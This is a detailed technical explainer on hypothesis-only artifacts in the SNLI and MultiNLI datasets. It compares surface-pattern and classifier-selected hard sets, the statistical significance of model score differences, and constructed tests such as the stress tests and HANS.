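They never set λ below 0.5, a minimum they based on the premises. Each premise appears with all three labels, so its wording should be almost useless for predicting the label. In both datasets, no premise pattern occurred with any one label as much as half the time. A hypothesis pattern above 0.5 is therefore more skewed toward one label than any pattern in the premises, which lack this bias. The minimum also ensures that no pattern can be tied to two labels at once.

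For the test sets, Liu and colleagues used a stricter λ of 0.8 for SNLI and 0.7 for MultiNLI. MultiNLI has fewer strong patterns, so a threshold of 0.8 would have left too few items. The table lists some of the strongest multi-word patterns that occur in at least 200 MultiNLI training items.

| Suggested label | Patterns in MultiNLI |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "It # possible" (71.7%), "There # a # # the" (70.8%), "There is an" (68.8%) |
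| Neutral | ", said the" (93.6%), "They wanted to" (81.4%), "the most popular" (78.7%) |
| Contradiction | "There are no" (92.4%), "does not # any" (91.9%), "no # on" (91.5%) |

A threshold of 0.7 narrowly excludes "There is an" from the list, along with the single words "addition" and "also", which are two of the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis.

### Easy, hard and dropped items

An item is easy if every listed pattern in its hypothesis suggests the gold label. It is hard if the hypothesis contains at least one listed pattern and none of them suggests the gold label. Liu and colleagues leave out items where only some of the patterns suggest the gold label, and items whose hypothesis contains no listed pattern.

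The three items below are invented, but their patterns and percentages come from the MultiNLI list. Each hypothesis is assumed to contain no other pattern on that list.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The island has two hotels, both near the harbor. | There are no hotels on the island. | Contradiction | "There are no" and "no # on" suggest contradiction | Easy |
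| The island's only hotel closed in 1990, and nobody has opened another. | There are no hotels on the island. | Entailment | "There are no" and "no # on" suggest contradiction | Hard |
| The island has two hotels, both near the harbor. | There are no hotels on the most popular beach. | Neutral | "There are no" and "no # on" suggest contradiction; "the most popular" suggests neutral | Dropped |

The easy and hard items have the same hypothesis, so a model that reads only hypotheses must give both the same answer and get at least one wrong. In the dropped item, "the most popular" points to the right answer and "There are no" points to the wrong one, so a model's answer would reveal little about its use of cues.

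An item can be kept even when its patterns point to different labels, as in a hard SNLI item from Liu and colleagues. The premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat while spectators watch. The hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat," and the gold label is entailment. The word "no" suggests contradiction (82.7%) and "his way" suggests neutral (82.4%). Both patterns are wrong, so the item is hard. The label is questionable, since a bare-chested man can have chest hair.

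Anyone reproducing the list will run into a small inconsistency in Liu and colleagues' example of an easy item. The hypothesis is "The dogs are playing on the bed", and one of its two patterns, "The dogs are # on", has four words, although the limit M is supposed to be 3. The other pattern, "bed" followed by a period, is within the limit and suggests the same label, so the item would be easy either way.

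### The hard set from MultiNLI's mismatched data

Since MultiNLI's test labels are not public, Liu and colleagues used the development sets. Because they had tuned their models on the matched set, they reported their MultiNLI results on the mismatched set.

| Source of the items | λ | Items with a gold label | Hard | Easy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test set | 0.8 | 9,824 | 327 | 1,760 | 7,737 |
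| MultiNLI matched development set | 0.7 | 9,815 | 410 | 1,032 | 8,373 |
| MultiNLI mismatched development set | 0.7 | 9,832 | 371 | 1,085 | 8,376 |

The hard set is just under 4% of the mismatched data and the easy set is about 11%. The remaining 85% contain either no listed pattern or conflicting ones, and *HypoNLI* doesn't give separate figures for the two groups.

*HypoNLI* names the easy set first when it reports these sizes, which would mean 371 easy items and 1,085 hard ones. The order must be a slip. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reused the mismatched hard set in a benchmark of ten adversarial datasets and gave its size as 0.37 thousand. It would also make little sense for patterns that are right more than 70% of the time in the training data to be wrong about three quarters of the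 time in the evaluation data.

A similar mix-up affects the sizes of the full development sets. The benchmark paper's table lists 9,832 matched items and 9,815 mismatched ones. But the benchmark also includes a dataset made by swapping the premise and hypothesis of every mismatched item, which should therefore be the same size as the mismatched set. The file information on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, lists 9,832 examples for this swapped dataset.

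The sizes also indicate how well the patterns carry over to new genres. Among the easy and hard items together, the patterns predict the gold label 72% of the time in the matched data and 75% in the mismatched data. The change of genre alone did not make the patterns less reliable, which is expected if the patterns come from the writing task.

The test set has only 371 items, so each answer changes a model's accuracy by about 0.27 percentage points. If a model scores 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points. Small differences between models on this set are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

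The mismatched hard set appears in the benchmark as PI-SP. "PI" stands for partial input, meaning cues that a model can use without the premise, and "SP" for surface pattern. The dataset card on Hugging Face gives its original name as "MNLI-Hard", which is easy to confuse with another hard subset of MultiNLI that Gururangan and colleagues selected by a different method. The card also describes PI-SP as the items that surface patterns fail to classify correctly, which is too broad because it would include the thousands of hypotheses with no listed pattern. A hard item must contain at least one pattern that suggests a wrong label.

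Neither *HypoNLI* nor the dataset card reports the label counts for the 371 items, but they are probably uneven. Many contradiction patterns are well above 0.7, while even the strongest common entailment patterns barely reach it. Most hard items should therefore contain a pattern that suggests contradiction or neutral, which leaves few ways for an item labeled contradiction to qualify. If so, entailments would be overrepresented, which would favor a model that answers "entailment" too readily. The published example patterns each occur at least 200 times, but the minimum is 50, so rarer patterns could change this. Researchers who use the set should count its labels and compute the majority-class baseline instead of assuming it is one third.

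### Selecting hard items with a classifier

Gururangan and colleagues built their hard sets two years earlier without a list of patterns. They ran their hypothesis-only fastText classifier on the test items and put the ones it got wrong in the hard set and the rest in the easy set. For MultiNLI, the classifier also used four-character sequences and ignored words that occurred fewer than 10 times in the training data.

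This method leaves out no items, so its hard sets are far larger, with about a third of SNLI's test items and nearly half of MultiNLI's. The benchmark of ten datasets includes the SNLI version as PI-CD ("CD" for classifier detected), with about 3,200 items. At 75% accuracy, a set of that size has a margin of error of only 1.5 points.

The SNLI hard set can be downloaded from the Stanford NLP Group's official page for the dataset, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*. The MultiNLI versions come from private test data, so *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus*, that dataset's official page by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, points researchers to separate evaluations for them. Samuel Bowman, one of MultiNLI's creators, also co-wrote the artifact study, which may explain how the team could sort test items by label.

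A larger set is not necessarily a better test of shortcuts, because a classifier can mislabel a hypothesis that contains no misleading cue. FastText must assign a label even when the words carry no useful information, and it will then be wrong about two thirds of the time. Suppose that 28.5% of the mismatched hypotheses contained a perfect cue and the rest contained no information about the label. The classifier would get the 28.5% right, along with a third of the others by chance. Its accuracy would be 52.3%, which is what fastText scored on the mismatched test data. The hard set would contain nearly half of the items, even though none of them had a misleading cue.

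Although real hypotheses are less neatly divided than those in the example, and many MultiNLI items do contain misleading words, a classifier's mistakes can include many items with weak cues or none. A surface-pattern hard set excludes such items, because each item in it contains at least one pattern that appeared with one particular label other than the item's own in more than 70% or 80% of its training occurrences.

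The classifier can find misleading items that the pattern list misses because each cue is weak. A hypothesis may contain "also", "addition" and several other words that each lean toward neutral without reaching 0.7. The pattern list leaves them out, but fastText combines them and may confidently predict neutral. If it does and the gold label is entailment, the item is misleading.

An explicit list of patterns lets a researcher see why each item was selected. For example, Liu and colleagues report that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions. Workers who needed to contradict a caption probably found playing video games a handy activity to write about. A researcher who considers this an artifact but thinks the link between "There are no" and contradiction is partly legitimate can score the two groups of items separately. FastText's predictions depend on many small weights,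 so the words behind a particular mistake are harder to identify.

A classifier-detected set also depends on the classifier. For their benchmark experiments, Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and it labeled 60.4% of the mismatched development set correctly. A hard set made from its errors would hold about 40% of the items, compared with nearly half for fastText. Some items would move from hard to easy because RoBERTa used a cue that fastText missed, and perhaps others because it used the plausibility of the hypothesis. A pattern list depends on the training data and a few published settings, so anyone who applies the same rules should get the same list.

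A third selected dataset in the benchmark falls between these methods. A simple classifier was trained on single words from both sentences and on word pairs with one word from each sentence. Each item was then scored for how misleading its words were, and the dataset consists of about 650 items with scores above 0.7. The threshold helps exclude items on which the classifier is merely guessing. Because the word pairs include words from the premise, the set tests for more than hypothesis-only cues.

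### How the selection rules affect the test

Lowering λ adds weaker patterns to the list and greatly increases the share of the data it covers. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues removed every training item that contained a listed pattern, then removed more items to keep the three labels equally common. In MultiNLI, this left 81.2% of the data at a λ of 0.8, 68.0% at 0.7 and 24.4% at 0.5. In SNLI, it left 67.4% at 0.8 and 4.0% at 0.5.

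Lowering the threshold adds patterns to the list, which can remove items from the hard set as well as add them, because a single pattern that suggests the gold label disqualifies an item. A very high threshold leaves strong patterns but few items that violate them. The hard sets for SNLI and MultiNLI are also difficult to compare because their thresholds differ. Patterns in SNLI's hard items were right more than 80% of the time in training, so a model that relies on them is more strongly biased toward the wrong answer than it would be on MultiNLI.

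Every pattern above the threshold counts equally. A hypothesis with four patterns that suggest contradiction at 90% and one that suggests neutral at 71% would probably mislead a model if its gold label were neutral, but the rule drops it because its patterns conflict. A hypothesis with a single wrong pattern at 71% counts as hard, even if several words just below the threshold favor the right label. Long hypotheses contain more word sequences, so they are more likely to include conflicting patterns. Dropping conflicts gives a cleaner contrast between easy and hard items, but the hard set then leaves out some sentences in which cues could mislead a model.

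Because the hypotheses are unedited MultiNLI sentences, a model's errors can't be due to awkward edits or an unfamiliar style of writing. But researchers can use only what the workers wrote, so they cannot get another thousand items with "There are no", or the same hypothesis with a different premise. Easy and hard items may also differ in vocabulary, topic or the kind of inference they require, and mistaken labels may be more common among the hard ones.

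Selection by label also creates a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues raised this problem for training data. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will occur mostly in neutral and entailed items, and a model can learn that association instead. The hard set has this problem in an extreme form, because a listed pattern never occurs there with the label it suggests. Someone who knew the list could rule out that label without reading the premise and guess between the other two, with an expected accuracy of 50%. When a hypothesis contains patterns for two different labels, as in the toilet-seat example, the third label must be correct.

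A model is unlikely to learn this reversed rule from ordinary MultiNLI data, but it might learn it from similarly selected items. The easy set can detect this, because a model that always rejected the suggested label would get every easy item wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore look at both scores and expect an unbiased model to do about equally well on the two sets.

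## What do models score when the patterns mislead?

All six models that Liu and colleagues tested in *HypoNLI* were much more accurate on the easy sets, where the patterns suggested the right label, than on the hard sets. The difference was smaller for the better models, but they didn't necessarily rely less on the patterns.

### Scores on the easy and hard sets

The six models belong to two generations. InferSent, ESIM and DAM (the decomposable attention model, which compares the two sentences word by word) learn the task mainly from labeled NLI pairs. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a similar network, are pretrained. Liu and colleagues trained all six on MultiNLI and tested them on the mismatched development data.

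| Model | All items | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.4% | 92.7% | 54.4% | 38.3 |
| DAM | 70.5% | 92.0% | 55.1% | 36.9 |
| ESIM | 76.7% | 93.9% | 65.6% | 28.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.4% | 95.2% | 75.0% | 20.2 |
| XLNet-base | 86.5% | 96.3% | 78.2% | 18.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.2% | 96.5% | 81.4% | 15.1 |

The gap (the easy score minus the hard score) falls from 38 points for InferSent to 15 for RoBERTa, because hard accuracy rises by 27 points and easy accuracy by less than 4. A model that always followed the patterns would score 100% on the easy set and 0% on the hard set, but even InferSent often gave the right answer when the pattern was misleading.

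The easy and hard items make up only about 15% of the data. Accuracy on the other 85%, calculated from the scores in the table and the sizes of the sets, is about 68% for InferSent and 86% for RoBERTa. Compared with these other items, RoBERTa scored about 5 points lower on the hard items and 10 points higher on the easy ones, while InferSent scored about 14 points lower and 24 points higher. For both models, roughly two thirds of the gap between easy and hard items came from high scores on the easy items, and the rest from low scores on the hard ones.

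On SNLI, InferSent's gap was also 38.3 points, while RoBERTa's was 23.1, with 98.9% on the easy set and 75.8% on the hard set. RoBERTa's overall accuracy was 91.7%, higher than on MultiNLI, so a model can score well overall and still have a large gap. SNLI's stronger cues and the stricter threshold for its hard set may partly explain RoBERTa's large gap.

### What the gap measures

Overall accuracy barely reflects errors on hard items, because these make up less than 4% of the mismatched data. If RoBERTa had answered all of them correctly, its overall score would have risen by only 0.7 points.

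Hard accuracy measures how often a model finds the right answer despite a misleading cue. It also depends on the model's general ability, since a weak model makes many mistakes on any kind of item. The gap between the model's scores on easy and hard items is supposed to correct for this.

The correction is incomplete, as a calculation illustrates. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share c of the items and follows the cue whenever it can't. It gets all the easy items right but only a share c of the hard ones, so its gap is 1 − c. On items without a cue, it guesses among the three labels when it can't work out the answer, so its accuracy is c + (1 − c)/3. Helpful cues therefore raise its score by twice as much as misleading cues lower it, which is close to the pattern in the MultiNLI results.

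If c is set to the hard scores of InferSent and RoBERTa, the formula predicts 69.6% and 87.6% accuracy on items without a cue. Their actual scores on the other 85% of the data were about 68.2% and 86.3%. The fit is only rough, because no model got every easy item right and many of the other items contain weak or conflicting cues. But the calculation shows that solving more items can shrink the gap a great deal, even if a model still follows the cue on every item it can't solve.

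The error rates also suggest a general improvement. From InferSent to RoBERTa, the error rate fell by 59% on MultiNLI's hard items, 52% on its easy items and 57% overall. RoBERTa was still about five times as likely to be wrong on a hard item as on an easy one, compared with six times for InferSent. On SNLI, this ratio rose from about 15 to 22. The narrower gaps are good evidence that the newer models were better at the task, but weaker evidence that they had stopped using cues.

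A gap can even narrow because a model gets worse, as happened when Liu and colleagues retrained ESIM on the quarter of MultiNLI left after they filtered out patterns at the 0.5 threshold.

| ESIM's training data | All items | Easy | Hard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MultiNLI | 76.7% | 93.9% | 65.6% | 28.3 |
| Items with patterns removed | 67.0% | 75.2% | 63.6% | 11.6 |

The gap fell by more than half, but the retrained model was less accurate on both sets. Ranking models by the gap alone would put it above RoBERTa, which scored almost 18 points higher on the hard items, and would put random guessing above both, because its expected gap is zero.

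*Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection to the gap between easy and hard accuracy. A model may use the premise on an easy item even though the hypothesis alone would be enough, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model took a shortcut. The easy items may also be simpler for other reasons. A narrower gap is a clear improvement only if accuracy on hard items rises without a large loss on the other items.

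### Scores on classifier-detected hard sets

Gururangan and colleagues had found a similar contrast in 2018 with their larger hard sets, made up of the items that fastText gets wrong without seeing the premise. The best of the three models they tested was the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), which compares the words of the two sentences in detail. On MultiNLI's mismatched test data, it scored 76.5% overall, 86.8% on the easy items and 64.4% on the hard ones. The gap between easy and hard items was 22.4 points for DIIN, 26.3 for ESIM and 29.5 for DAM.

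Gururangan and colleagues concluded that most of the models' success came from the easy items and that the models relied heavily on artifacts. For MultiNLI, the first claim is less striking than it sounds, because fastText's accuracy implies that 52% of the mismatched items are easy, and these account for about 59% of DIIN's correct answers. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard items is better evidence for their conclusion than the share of correct answers.

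On SNLI, the surface-pattern hard set is the more difficult of the two. Liu and colleagues tested all six of their SNLI-trained models on both sets.

| Model | Surface-pattern hard set | Classifier-detected hard set | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 58.9% | 69.3% | 10.4 |
| DAM | 62.1% | 72.0% | 9.9 |
| ESIM | 68.2% | 75.2% | 7.0 |
| BERT-base | 71.2% | 80.3% | 9.1 |
| XLNet-base | 73.6% | 80.7% | 7.1 |
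| RoBERTa-base | 75.8% | 82.7% | 6.9 |

The stricter selection may explain the difference, since fastText's mistakes can include items with weak cues or none. Suppose half of the classifier-detected items had cues as misleading as those in the surface-pattern set. If BERT scored 71.2% on that half and 89.4% on the rest, slightly below its overall accuracy of 90.5%, it would average 80.3%, which is its actual score on the classifier-detected items. The true proportions are unknown, and the surface-pattern set may also contain more items with doubtful labels.

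The order is less clear on MultiNLI. ESIM scored 65.6% on the surface-pattern set but 58.9% on the classifier-detected one. However, these figures come from two research teams whose versions of ESIM differed by 3.6 points in overall accuracy. One team also used the development set, while the other used the test set.

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) provides a closer comparison. Its BERT-base model, trained on ordinary MultiNLI data, averaged 73.7% on the 371 surface-pattern items and 77.8% on a hard set that a classifier picked out of the mismatched development data. The surface-pattern set was again harder, but by only 4 points, which could be due to chance with 371 items.

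The gap between SNLI's easy and hard sets, which were separated using a classifier, persists in later tests. Ignatev and colleagues drew small samples of 276 hypotheses from the easy set and 285 from the hard set. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 98.9% on the easy sample and 83.1% on the hard one. GPT-4o, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, scored 96.3% and 85.6%.

### Ten models on the 371 items

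For their 2020 benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained ten models on MultiNLI and tested them on the mismatched hard set, PI-SP. Four of the models were larger or modified versions of ones in *HypoNLI*. Each score is the median of three training runs.

| Model | All mismatched items | PI-SP |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 70.5% | 55.3% |
| InferSent with ELMo (pretrained word representations) | 72.5% | 59.8% |
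| DAM | 70.3% | 54.4% |
| ESIM | 77.3% | 66.3% |
| BERT-base | 83.5% | 73.9% |
| BERT-large | 85.7% | 75.5% |
| XLNet-base | 86.6% | 77.9% |
| XLNet-large | 89.3% | 81.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 80.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9% | 79.2% |

The benchmark has no matching easy set, so these results don't show the gap between easy and hard accuracy. RoBERTa-base scored 76.6% on PI-CD, the benchmark's copy of SNLI's classifier-detected hard set. That score isn't directly comparable with the 80.9% on PI-SP, because the model was trained on MultiNLI and PI-CD comes from SNLI. The SNLI-trained RoBERTa in *HypoNLI* scored 82.7% on the PI-CD items.

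RoBERTa-large scored higher than RoBERTa-base on the full mismatched set but 1.7 points lower on PI-SP. It answered 294 PI-SP items correctly, six fewer than RoBERTa-base.

### How much of a difference is chance

Researchers usually want to know how a model handles misleading cues in general, and the 371 items are only a sample of the sentences that could test this. Another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much:

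SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of items. At 80% accuracy on 371 items, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points (1.96 standard errors) in each direction. RoBERTa-base's score of 80.9% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 77% to 85%.

The difference between two models is even less certain, because both scores have errors. If the errors are independent and about equally large, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 2.9 points at around 80% accuracy. Two models therefore have to differ by about 5.8 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

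By this standard, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, in both sizes, are all significantly better on PI-SP than any of the four older systems. The closest pair, ESIM and BERT-base, differ by 7.6 points. Among the six newer models, however, only three of the 15 possible pairs pass:

- RoBERTa-base and BERT-base, which differ by 7.0 points
- XLNet-large and BERT-base, which differ by 7.8 points
- XLNet-large and BERT-large, which differ by 6.2 points

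Even these three would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons. The main result in *HypoNLI* is much more secure. The 95% intervals for the MultiNLI gaps are about 33 to 44 points for InferSent and 11 to 19 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's gap is 8 points larger on SNLI than on MultiNLI, which also exceeds the margin of error of about 6 points for that comparison.

### Comparing models item by item

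These calculations treat the models' scores as coming from separate samples, although every model answered the same 371 items. An unusually hard sample would lower both models' scores, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the difference. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the models item by item, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such comparisons for language models in general.

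The standard paired test for accuracy is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain. It ignores the items that both models get right or both get wrong, and uses only the other two groups:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of items that only the first model gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right. The difference is significant at the 5% level if χ² is above 3.84.

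The benchmark's table of accuracies doesn't contain these counts, but one can estimate them. Card and colleagues used the predictions of ten strong models on ordinary test sets to derive a formula for how often two models agree. It implies that two models with accuracies near 80% would disagree on 13% to 14% of items, or about 50 of the 371. RoBERTa-base would be right on 28 of those and RoBERTa-large on the other 22. This gives a χ² of 0.72, far too low to be significant.

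With 50 disagreements, one model would need a lead of 14 items, or 3.8 points, to be significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the rule of thumb that, in many evaluations of language models, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. That would make the required difference on PI-SP about 4 points instead of 5.8. The leads of RoBERTa-large over BERT-base (5.3 points) and RoBERTa-base over BERT-large (5.4 points) would then probably be significant. If models disagree more often on hard items than on ordinary ones, the required difference would be larger.

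Even a paired test often misses small differences between models when the test set is small. Card and colleagues consider a 500-item test on which two models agree 90% of the time and one is truly 2 points better. McNemar's test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it did, the observed difference would be 1.9 times the true one on average, because only an unusually large observed difference can reach significance. With 2,000 items, the test would detect the difference nearly 80% of the time.

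### Differences between training runs

The same kind of model can also score differently each time it is trained, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Repeating the training with more random seeds measures this variation but not the sampling error. For the six models in both *HypoNLI* and the benchmark, the two hard scores differ by at most 1.1 points. This suggests that the results are reproducible on these 371 items, but not that they would be the same on another 371.

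Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base five times and found a standard deviation of 1.4 points on PI-SP. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.4 points over ten runs of BERT-base on SNLI's classifier-detected hard set, which has 3,261 items, nearly nine times as many as PI-SP. If the runs' errors on different items were independent, PI-SP's smaller size alone would raise the standard deviation from 0.4 to about 1.2 points, which would explain most of the difference.

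Different items or training runs could therefore easily produce the 1.7-point difference between the two RoBERTa models. RoBERTa-large also scores higher than RoBERTa-base on larger hard sets. On the classifier-detected set from MultiNLI's mismatched data, Wu and colleagues report averages of 85.4% for RoBERTa-large and 81.9% for RoBERTa-base. On PI-CD, the benchmark scores are 80.0% and 76.6%. RoBERTa-large's lower score on PI-SP is probably due to chance.

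## What do test sets with written or edited sentences add?

When a model gets one of the 371 hard MultiNLI items wrong, the cause may be a rare word in the hypothesis or a difficult inference rather than the misleading pattern. Researchers who only select items cannot remove the pattern to see whether the model's answer changes. For a constructed test set, researchers write, generate or edit the sentences, so they can change one feature while keeping the rest of an item the same. They can also produce thousands of items. However, the sentences are less natural, and researchers sometimes introduce new cues when constructing them.

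### Changing a single word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) uses captions from SNLI's training data as premises. Each hypothesis replaces one word of the caption, or occasionally a short phrase. A synonym or a more general term produces an entailment, and a term that excludes the original produces a contradiction. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event. Three crowdworkers checked each pair.

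Nobody wrote these hypotheses from scratch to fit a label, so they should contain few of the wording patterns that reveal SNLI's labels. Every replacement word also occurs in the training data. Even so, DAM's accuracy fell from 84.7% on SNLI's test set to 51.9% on the new set, and ESIM's fell from 87.9% to 65.6%. The new items are easier for people, whose estimated accuracy is 94.1% on them and 87.7% on SNLI's.

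Much of the drop seems to come from missing knowledge of word meanings. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, scored 83.5%. The ordinary ESIM got 40.2% of the test pairs right when their two words had never appeared together in a training contradiction, and 98.5% when they had done so at least 100 times. It also got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, but Glockner and colleagues suspect that it was responding to the many shared words rather than recognizing synonyms.

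The set is seriously imbalanced. Of its 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the study. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend the set only as a supplement to SNLI's ordinary test.

### Adding words that change nothing

Another approach is to add words that leave the label unchanged. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) examined the errors of a strong MultiNLI system and attributed 29% of them to the amount of word overlap between the two sentences and 13% to negation words. They then built six "stress tests" for such weaknesses.

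Three of the tests use tautologies, statements that are true in every situation. If a hypothesis h follows from a premise, then "h and true is true" must follow from it too, and the same reasoning applies to contradictory and neutral pairs. The word overlap test appends "and true is true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development data, which reduces the share of words the two sentences have in common. The negation test appends "and false is not true" instead. In one item, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the edited hypothesis is "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true". Each test has about 9,800 items from the matched data and as many from the mismatched data.

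The two tests together provide a useful comparison, because they differ only in the added phrase. The table gives accuracy on the mismatched data.

| System | Unedited | "and true is true" | "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked encoder (Nie and Bansal) | 74.8% | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| Gated-attention encoder (Chen and colleagues) | 72.8% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| RiverCorners | 71.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
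| InferSent | 70.6% | 50.2% | 46.6% |

Adding "and true is true" lowered the systems' scores by 14 to 28 points. Switching to the phrase with "not" lowered them by only another 4 to 7, so most of the drop on the negation test had little to do with negation.

The types of error support this. If "not" had triggered the shortcut, the systems should have labeled more entailed and neutral items as contradictions. Naik and colleagues found no such increase. Instead, the systems wrongly answered "neutral" more often, probably because the added words reduced the word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. The test was meant to measure the effect of a cue within the hypothesis, but it mostly measured the effect of this overlap.

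The third tautology test appends "and true is true" five times to the premise, to see whether a long premise distracts the model. The other three stress tests do not use tautologies:

- The spelling test swaps or replaces a letter in one word of the hypothesis.
- The antonym test replaces a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". It has 3,295 pairs, all labeled as contradictions. InferSent scored 10.2% on the mismatched ones.
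- The numerical test changes quantities in sentences from algebra problems and has 7,596 pairs. None of the systems beat chance.

The numerical test also shows that generating items by a fixed procedure can create new cues. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that three simple rules classify 82% of its items correctly without any arithmetic. One rule, answering "neutral" whenever the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", is right 95% of the time. Naik and colleagues put these phrases in front of changed quantities to form entailed hypotheses, then swapped the two sentences of each pair to make a neutral one.

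By this recipe, "more than" and "less than" should appear in the hypotheses of entailed pairs and the premises of neutral ones, but Liu, Schwartz and Smith counted the reverse. The released data may swap the premises and hypotheses. Either way, the phrases are closely tied to particular labels.

### Shared words without entailment

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) directly tests cues in how the premise and hypothesis relate. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) suspected that models treat a hypothesis as entailed if all its words appear in the premise. They defined three such heuristics, each after the first a special case of the one above it in the table. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy on items where the heuristic is right and where it is wrong.

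| Heuristic | What the premise supposedly entails | Premise and hypothesis where it fails | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
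| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 templates and generated 1,000 items from each. Half the items are entailments. The other half are labeled "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. The nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either order, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it describes something absurd.

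Training on MultiNLI encourages models to learn these heuristics. Its training data contain 2,158 items that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right for 89% of them. That would pass the 70% threshold for a surface pattern, but a search of the hypotheses alone can't find the heuristic.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but labeled nearly everything in HANS as entailment. DAM and ESIM got no more than 3% of the non-entailed items right for any of the HANS heuristics. Averaging accuracy over the entailed and non-entailed halves would hide this, since a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still reports the problem in its fine-tuned baseline models, which labeled 94.7% of HANS items as entailments.

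### Why HANS scores vary between training runs

A single HANS score is weak evidence about a type of model, because scores can vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

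These differences seem to reflect different solutions to the task. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models, in which the runs that did well on lexical overlap and the runs that failed lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

Zhou and colleagues explain why so many test items don't produce a stable score. Let xᵢ be 1 if a model answers item i correctly and 0 otherwise. The variance of its accuracy A over training runs is then:

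Var(A) = (1/n²) × [ Σ Var(xᵢ) + Σ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) ]

The second sum covers all pairs of different items. It is small if the items' results vary independently. But items from one template tend to become right or wrong together, so generating more of them doesn't cancel out the variation.

After adjusting for dataset size, Zhou and colleagues found that the standard deviation of BERT-base's scores between runs was about 11 times as large on HANS as on MultiNLI's matched data. Scores on HANS's 30,000 items therefore vary about as much as scores on 250 MultiNLI items would (30,000 divided by 11 squared). On SNLI's classifier-detected hard set, the adjusted figure was close to MultiNLI's, which is an advantage of selecting varied, natural sentences. Scores on HANS are still unstable in recent work. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% ± 9.8 points for ordinary BERT-base models on the non-entailed lexical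 overlap items.

### Selecting items by the words in both sentences

Each template or edit tests only one way in which grammar affects meaning. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) showed this in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* with two edited sets. In one, they swapped the subject and object of 971 SNLI captions. In the other, which has 1,783 items, they attached the same adjective to a different noun in each sentence of a pair. ESIM initially got 2.1% of the swapped pairs right. Additional training on swapped pairs raised this to 99.1%, but accuracy on the adjective pairs rose only from 4.8% to 6.5%.

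They therefore built a broader test, the compositionality test, from existing items. Its MultiNLI part is the set of about 650 items in the 2020 benchmark whose words mislead a simple classifier. That classifier uses nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, singly and in pairs across the two sentences, but not their order. For an item x with gold label c*, they defined the lexically misleading score as the highest probability that the classifier gives to any wrong label:

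LMS(x, c*) = max p(c | x), over all labels c other than c*

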